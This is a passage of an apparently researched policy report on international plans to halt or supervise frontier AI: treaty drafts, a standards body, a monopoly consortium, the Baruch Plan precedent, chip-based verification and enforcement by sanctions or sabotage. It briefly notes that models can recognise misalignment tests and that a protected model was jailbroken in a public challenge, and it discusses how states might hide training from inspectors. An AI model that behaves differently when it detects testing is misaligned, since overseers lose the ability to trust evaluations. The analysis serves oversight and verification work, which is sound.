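The early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen, and none of them requires either country to stop training. But the path has no timetable, and the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, the first three stages would have to be finished within months. Delay would also make the task harder, because there would be more chips to find and stronger models already in use.

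### The book's treaty and ControlAI's plan

Yudkowsky and Soares published another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, alongside their book. It has the same compute limits and much of the same text, but creates a central agency to do the monitoring. All members would belong to the agency's conference. A 15-seat council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and take most decisions by majority vote, so a majority could order an inspection that the United States or China opposed. That is fairer to smaller countries and would work better in a dispute with a great power, but it gives the two governments whose participation matters most a reason not to join. MIRI's later draft gives those two governments most of the power.

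The book's treaty also restricts more research. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all research into AI other than machine learning. Monitors could track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. MIRI's version is narrower but leaves more to officials' judgment. The two drafts also differ on how to begin. The notes to the book's treaty advise against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

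ControlAI's proposal is less detailed. Miotti's June 2026 essay proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement to ban it everywhere. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against countries that do not join. The essay sets no compute limit and does not propose a general ban on research, which makes it easier to support but harder to enforce. Miotti earlier helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would forbid developing AI systems using more than a set amount of compute. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build stable international oversight. Scientists would then work out how to make powerful AI that stays under human control.

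### When would a halt end?

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. But none of these conditions is in the articles, which let the Council raise the limits by consensus. The United States and China could agree to end the halt at any time, and either could prolong it indefinitely by refusing. The conference version presents the plan as one way to carry out the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which required strong public support as well as scientific consensus, but the Council would not have to consult the public.

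*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. It grades them partly on whether they track the real danger and on how easily everyone could verify that they had been met. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed eight cases, from nuclear arms control to ozone protection, and found none that specified what achievement would end the whole treaty. They mostly have rules for states that want to leave before the treaty's purpose is fulfilled.

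| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The date comes before the solution, and developers have spent the wait preparing to race |
| Consent of every member | Medium | High | One state keeps the limits after the danger has passed |
| Expert approval or a passed safety test | High | Medium | The experts disagree, or the test misses the danger |
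| No serious AI incidents for a time | Medium | High | Weak systems stay safe but stronger ones do not, or someone stages incidents to prolong the halt |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Governments never agree to create it |

If ending the halt depended on scientific consensus, someone would have to decide which scientists count and what they must agree on. Finke points out that an expert council might estimate the probability of catastrophe if development resumed, and governments could reject its answer because they weighed the risks differently. A council worried about extinction might approve a system that a government feared would cause mass unemployment. Companies would also have billions of dollars at stake, and would probably fund research that supported resuming development.

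A safety test would be more precise, but a model can pass a test without being safe. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Tests for misalignment are even less reliable, since models can often recognise them. A test that developers knew about for years would also become a target to train for.

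A vote could settle disagreements among the experts, but its result would depend on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, countries eager for economic growth could outvote those that feared disaster. A unanimity rule would let a country behind in AI block its rivals indefinitely. Neither rule would guarantee a correct decision, so a vote works best as a final check after the tests and expert reviews.

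Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, which would need the member states' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A short term makes sense given how little anyone knows now, and governments might accept it more readily than an unlimited halt. But the plan makes resumption too easy, because if members failed to agree on either conditions or an extension, the limits would lapse without anyone having shown that the danger was gone. It would be safer to keep the limits in place and let a large majority of members raise them in steps, after independent experts had published their evidence.

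Any state could also leave early. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI found no earlier treaty that asks so much of a country that leaves, and a government that withdrew to build superintelligence would be the least willing to comply.

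## Could an international body supervise or run AI development instead?

Governments that want safer frontier AI without halting development could give an international body power over AI companies, or let it do the development itself. The mildest proposals would have this body write tests and certify models, as regulators certify aircraft. Stronger ones would send inspectors into data centres, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or set up a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The most ambitious would create a single organisation and ban everyone else from building frontier AI.

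### Setting standards

In aviation, governments agree on minimum standards through a United Nations agency, and national regulators certify the aircraft. The UN agency cannot ground a plane, but a country can turn away airlines from states that ignore the standards.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up on the model of FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would test the most capable models for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate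 a slowdown among developers.

Demis Hassabis's plan is less international than the headline of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) suggests. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but mentions no seats for foreign governments, and he only hopes that shared international standards will follow. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the only reason he gives foreign companies to take part is access to the American market. That gives a Chinese developer with few American customers much less reason to join than a company with many.

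*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for the idea within a week, and OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with other developers, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now planning their own authority. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law makes most of them join, and a federal agency can overrule it. A body run by AI companies alone would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal agency above it. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a common standards framework in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting only if governments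 and civil society helped to write the standards and someone could enforce them.

### Inspecting the developers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency does not own or build power stations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this nuclear arrangement and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for AI, because both combine legal duties with technical inspection.

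The researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a version for AI in 2025. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an International AI Agency would monitor and certify the national regulatory systems. Under a separate agreement, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Its companies would keep the chips they had but might be unable to buy more, which is a serious threat in an industry that constantly needs new hardware. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, since American companies design most of those chips, and it will weaken against China as China's own chip industry improves.

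The IAEA's weaknesses would matter even more for AI. Its 35-country board can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes closed to inspectors. An AI agency that similarly exempted the leading powers would be unable to inspect most frontier development, which happens in the United States and China.

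### Sharing a laboratory

CERN's member states jointly own its particle accelerators and pay for them roughly in proportion to national income. Each state has one vote on the governing council and can leave after giving notice. CERN has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere.

People use "CERN for AI" to mean several things. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used it to describe a €20 billion plan for large data centres that European scientists and companies could share. That year the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew up a fuller plan for a laboratory with its own chips and researchers that would try to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It put the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years.

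An international AI laboratory modelled on CERN could give governments expertise that they now have to get from AI companies. But CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results, and a laboratory that published an efficient new training method would help careless developers everywhere. And unless governments also restrained the companies, a laboratory that built frontier models would be one more competitor.

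### Allowing only one builder

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* to solve that problem by making the joint laboratory a monopoly. Training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in MIRI's draft agreement, would be illegal everywhere else. Cloud companies in member states would have to block them, and members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

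MAGIC would work at one heavily guarded site with no internet connection, in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Scientists who revealed its secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not do similar work elsewhere. The consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. Whenever it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. All members would share the benefits, beginning with specialised tools for science and medicine.

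Nobody knows how to prove that a large model is safe, so MAGIC might spend years at the first stage. On a strict reading, the proposal is to halt development and set up a research institute.

*Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Whether the consortium's oversight was democratic would depend on who voted and how, which Hausenloy and his co-authors do not specify.

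| | Who would own the chips | Who would vote | Who could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers and cloud companies, as now | A board with independent experts | Developers at first; later only by giving up the American market |
| Inspection agency on the IAEA model | Developers and cloud companies, as now | Member states, through a board | Member states, at the risk of losing chip imports |
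| Laboratory on the CERN model | The laboratory, for its own work only | Member states, one vote each | Any member, after notice |
| MAGIC | The consortium, for frontier work; companies, for smaller runs | Not specified | Not specified |

### What the United Nations can do now

The UN has no AI body of any of these kinds. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) dates the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI to March 2024. Later that year, an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The group considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend creating one yet.

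The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They serve as individuals and produce a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's benefits and risks, which may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI.

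Neither can enter a data centre, demand a company's records, set a binding limit or punish anyone. The panel could still be useful if governments ever made the end of a halt depend on scientific agreement, because someone would have to report whether scientists agreed. But a yearly report is slow when several new generations of models can appear between editions.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology before. In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of experts advising the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race. Their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would have spread the plants among many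 countries, so no country could seize them all if the system collapsed.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gives two arguments for a monopoly that apply equally to AI. The first is that if only the authority may run dangerous plants, anyone else's plant is "an unambiguous danger signal". Under a monopoly like MAGIC, an inspector would only have to find a large training run, whereas an inspector at a private data centre has to work out what a run is for and whether it is safe. The second is that an authority that leads the world in knowledge can recognise misuse that less expert inspectors would miss.

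Baruch added terms that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that his plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out.

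Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying them all within three months. Controls would come afterwards, and the veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Papers from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection that November, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides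 that his country wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

The American offer was not entirely sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

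The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a full monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failure cannot establish that, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock might have changed the outcome. But they also find so many causes of failure that better diplomacy alone would probably not have saved the plan.

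### How far the comparison goes

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), AI researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although some want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

Creating MAGIC would raise much the same problem of who goes first. American companies would have to surrender their best models and China would have to open its data centres, and whichever acted first would be exposed if the other did not follow through. Inspection would also raise the same difficulty as in 1946, when any scheme thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

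AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead its development, that it already has large economic uses and that outsiders can detect nuclear activity more easily. They add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can retaliate after any attack. This later made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits, but AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. AI has also caused nothing comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, which was fresh in governments' minds when they negotiated in 1946.

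Other differences make AI easier to regulate internationally than nuclear weapons. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. A bomb also stays under its owner's control, whereas if nobody could control a superintelligence, as MIRI argues, each government would lose less by giving it up. That argument will persuade only leaders who accept its premise. A president who expects the system to obey will see much the same advantage in it that Stalin saw in the bomb.

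### Would one project be safer than several?

A monopoly on frontier AI could give its managers more power than any company or government has now. Competing companies and rival states currently limit one another, and a single project would remove much of that protection. Supporters can reply that a few executives and two governments already make most of the important decisions, so a joint project would at least give other countries a voice, but this reply is good only if the charter gives those countries real votes.

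A good charter would make the project easier to stop than to speed up. In a consortium of 20 countries, training a stronger model might need 15 votes, while any six members could shut down existing work. Those six would need a physical way to do it, since anyone who had seized the project would ignore a vote. Countries that were behind might abuse this power to stall their rivals, but an unnecessary delay is usually easier to recover from than a coup.

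The 1946 safeguard of spreading nuclear plants around the world would not work as well for AI. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might need about 12 months to make a bomb, which would give others time to respond. A thief who copied a finished AI model could use it as soon as he had enough chips, and every extra site would be another place to steal it from. Hausenloy and his co-authors would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because a single laboratory might stifle new ideas about safety, but they accept that a network would be harder to secure.

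Another objection is that the project might speed up the research it was meant to slow, because it would combine the best scientists with government money and an enormous supply of chips. MAGIC's defenders can answer that a monopoly has no rival, so it can wait. But many countries would join because of the promise of shared medicines and wealth, and their governments would soon want results. The answer fails for a project with competitors. Belfield, for instance, also proposes a joint American and allied project to carry out frontier training, which would still face competition from China.

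Countries left out of an international consortium would have more reason to compete with it or attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Beijing would see a consortium that included the United States but not China as such a project, even if its charter were peaceful.

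Opening membership to every country would reduce that fear but let in more spies. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest that all countries could join the ban on outside development, while only a carefully screened group of scientists worked on the most advanced models. Most members would depend on a small group of insiders whose work they could not see, much as the public depends on OpenAI and Anthropic today.

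## Could a halt be verified and enforced?

Under either a halt or a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI, if a government or company secretly trained a forbidden model, others would have to find out in time to stop it. Plans for detecting such training start with chips, because anyone can copy or hide software, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors.

### Why start with chips?

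Very few companies can make those processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody could build a second supply chain like this in secret, and in an emergency governments could stop new production by closing a handful of plants.

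Large numbers of chips are also hard to run in secret. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that MIRI's draft agreement uses as its unit, draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The power turns into heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verifying a halt into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking how known ones are used. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, as dangerous work becomes possible in smaller facilities. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus on chips inspectors already know about.

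### From the factory to the data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of governing AI compute by how ready they are. Governments can already restrict chip exports and search customs data for suspicious trade. A register tracking each chip from factory to destruction would need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough.

Exporters and officials often lose track of chips after they are sold. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, describes large-scale smuggling. This smuggling has proved almost impossible to stop because the US agency that enforces export controls has so few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

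One remedy is to require chips to support remote location checks. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years.

Congress is considering location checks in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says the representatives never put this in writing.

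Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would let officials choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Surprise inspections would be much better. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, but most chips are in the United States, and a halt would have to cover those too.

A register of existing chips could begin with a few large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

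The remaining chips would take longer to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million chips in one place would draw as much power as the world's largest data centres, so undeclared chips are probably in smaller groups.

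Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the world's stock. One per cent of that stock is about 200,000 chips, which together could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 AI sites, which its staff track through satellite images and building permits. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation usually identify such a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that company announcements did not always match the images. Images are therefore a useful check on official claims, but they do not show the number or type of chips inside a building.

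Small sites are much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The table gives rough prospects for sites of different sizes. Its times assume, as before, that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% use.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Could analysts pick it out by satellite? | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP |
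|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Seldom | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very probably | 7 hours | 29 days |

Governments could use satellites fairly well to enforce a ban on training runs as large as the biggest of 2025. They could not enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP this way, because a site with only 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. Because the ceiling includes a safety margin, a small breach would probably not produce a dangerous model in the first years.

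Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres, which draw steady power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so someone would have to visit to tell them apart.

### What inspectors can check

On-site inspectors can already count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, seal equipment and return without warning. Learning what the chips are computing is harder, because companies and armies will not show their code to a rival's inspectors.

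In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked for ways to check this without exposing secrets. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it offers little reassurance about small sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder that both sides could trust.

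| Method | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classifier | Software recognises AI training from power use and network traffic | 95% accurate with cooperative users; no systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Replayed training | The developer saves copies of a model during training, and inspectors rerun sections to see whether the results match | Research |
| Power sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation, and the declared work must add up to it | Research |
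| Gateway recorder | A device fingerprints all data entering and leaving the site, which must later match the declared work | Schematic design |
| On-chip meter | The chip counts its own operations and could stop at a licensed limit | No working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough, so they could take until the 2030s. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment: verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough, although most methods need years of research.

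The crude fallback, as in MIRI's draft, is to switch the chips off, and inspectors can check that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a last resort because people would also lose the use of existing models. A halt signed in 2027 would probably have to rely on switching chips off more than its supporters would like.

### Insiders and spies

Whistleblower programmes, interviews with researchers and ordinary spying need little new technology. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). An international body could offer rewards and asylum to people who report secret training.

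The larger a secret project is, the more likely someone is to report it. If each member of staff independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of 200 does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 staff, it is about 18%. But a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families, so real decisions are not independent and the true chance may be much lower. Automated research would reduce it further, because a secret project would need fewer people.

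### Where verification is weakest

Smaller sites could matter more if developers learn to spread training across many of them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of clusters that nobody monitors, or monitoring more of them.

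Models that already exist are a harder problem. A model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a company deleted every copy of a dangerous model, no one knows how it could prove that to a rival. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. Given how much research Claude and OpenAI's agents already do, governments may have little time left.

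Some research needs hardly any hardware. A mathematician can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips. Interviews and checks on researchers' jobs would not catch every promising idea. The longer a halt lasted, the more such ideas could undermine it.

### How quickly would a compute limit lose its force?

A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods become *r* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what would have taken 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP at the start. With a threefold gain each year, a run at the limit after four years would match an initial run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3⁴ = 81), which is close to the size of the largest runs of 2025.

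| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after 4 years | Time until it is worth 10²⁶ | Time until the limit must fall to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years | 19 months |
| 3 times | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁸ | 2 years | 6 months |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1.1 years | 3 months |

Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate, which now looks rather low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six and a second estimate of nine (with a range from three to 40). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50, though he says his answer might change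 from day to day.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure in the table. That figure measures how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's capabilities with less compute. Progress beyond the best existing models may be slower, because there is no stronger model to learn from. A halt has to prevent both kinds of progress, but progress beyond the best models is more dangerous.

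Progress would probably slow if large runs stopped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year. But runs of 10²⁴ FLOP are far larger, and Ho calculates from the same research that efficiency at 10²³ FLOP improved by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Better training data also explains much of the progress, and developers could keep using existing models to produce it.

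Nobody can therefore set a reliable schedule in advance for lowering the limit. Negotiators could agree on a default cut every six months, which members could cancel if tests showed it was unnecessary. The Technical Body in MIRI's draft would already test permitted models, and it could train some models at the limit with the newest permitted methods. If Ho's best guess is right, a yearly review would be too slow, because a permitted run would gain a factor of ten between meetings.

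But as the limit falls, inspectors must find smaller sites. In the satellite table, 1,000 chips need eight years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same chips could match the result of that run in about 36 days. Research restrictions are meant to prevent these gains, so a halt lasting decades would increasingly depend on the checks that work least well.

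### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the inspections continued until 2001, when their term under the treaty ended.

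In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile as early as 2008. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The end of inspections may not have caused the breach, because relations had also worsened for other reasons. But the inspections had given each side regular evidence that the other was complying, and nothing comparable replaced them. Barnett cites the later START treaties, which also allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites, as evidence that governments can accept such checks despite deep distrust.

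The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. By the simple arithmetic above, a secret shared by so many people should have come out within weeks.

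A frontier data centre, like a missile plant, is easier to monitor than a biological laboratory because it is large and has few innocent explanations. A small group working on better training methods is harder to monitor, as the laboratory is. As methods improve, more of the dangerous work could move from data centres to such groups.

### Punishing a violation

Finding a violation does little good if nobody acts on it. After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain pressed Moscow privately, and in 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and neither country was prepared to force it to.

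Countries that joined a halt could first refuse to sell chips, spare parts and cloud services to a violator, then impose wider sanctions. These measures would take years to have their full effect. They might deter a government that was considering a violation, but they could not stop a training run that had already begun. A country that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

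Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild. Their draft lets owners keep their chips, so the other members would have much less time to respond. Members could regain some of that time by keeping chips in many separate sites with slow connections between them, but this would make ordinary services less efficient and give inspectors more places to visit.

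Sabotage becomes tempting when time is short. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. A cyberattack could delay an AI project, but the project's staff might restart from a saved copy of the model, so the attackers might have to strike repeatedly.

Some supporters of a halt accept the use of force. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* repeats the line. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also be willing to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when the violator is weak, but a leader who fears superintelligence still has reason to fear nuclear retaliation. In the early 1960s, when China did not yet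 have a bomb, the United States considered attacking its nuclear facilities but decided against it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could restrain the great powers even without a treaty, if each would rather attack a rival's project than let it succeed. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the likely methods are cyberattacks on data centres, or physical strikes on them and their power supply. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project before it succeeds has little to gain by racing for superintelligence.

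Mutual assured AI malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. But a nuclear power only has to threaten a response to an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state would have to strike first, hitting a project in another country before the project had harmed anyone.

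The threat of sabotage works only if rivals detect the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty. The decisive step might be a better training method, which would not require a new building that satellites could photograph. An attack would also have to do lasting damage, and both sides would need to know roughly what would provoke one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds.

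The most serious objection is that threats meant to prevent a war could start one. A government that expected an attack on its data centres might hide them, put them under military protection or strike first. It might also see the bombing of one as the start of a larger attack. Defenders of the idea reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the tension comes from building superintelligence, which rivals could regard as an act of war even if no one had announced a policy of deterrence. They also propose measures to make the stand-off more stable.

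That reply is persuasive about a race, since a frightened government might attack even if no doctrine called for it. It is a weaker argument for relying on sabotage during a long halt, when small risks of a mistaken attack would add up. A 1% risk each year would mean about an 18% chance of at least one such attack in 20 years, and a 5% risk would mean about a 64% chance. Inspections would lower the risk by giving a suspicious government a way to check a site before attacking it. But MIRI's draft lets the United States and China veto short-notice inspections of their own suspected sites, where a mistaken attack would be most dangerous.

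## Would the United States, China and other states agree?

A government considering a halt has to decide whether it would be better off if every country stopped, and whether it expects the others to stop. Good inspections could persuade a government to sign if it wants a halt but expects cheating, but one that would rather win the race will refuse however good the inspections are. People often confuse the two questions, for example by saying that China would never want a halt because it would cheat.

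### Wanting a halt and expecting others to keep it

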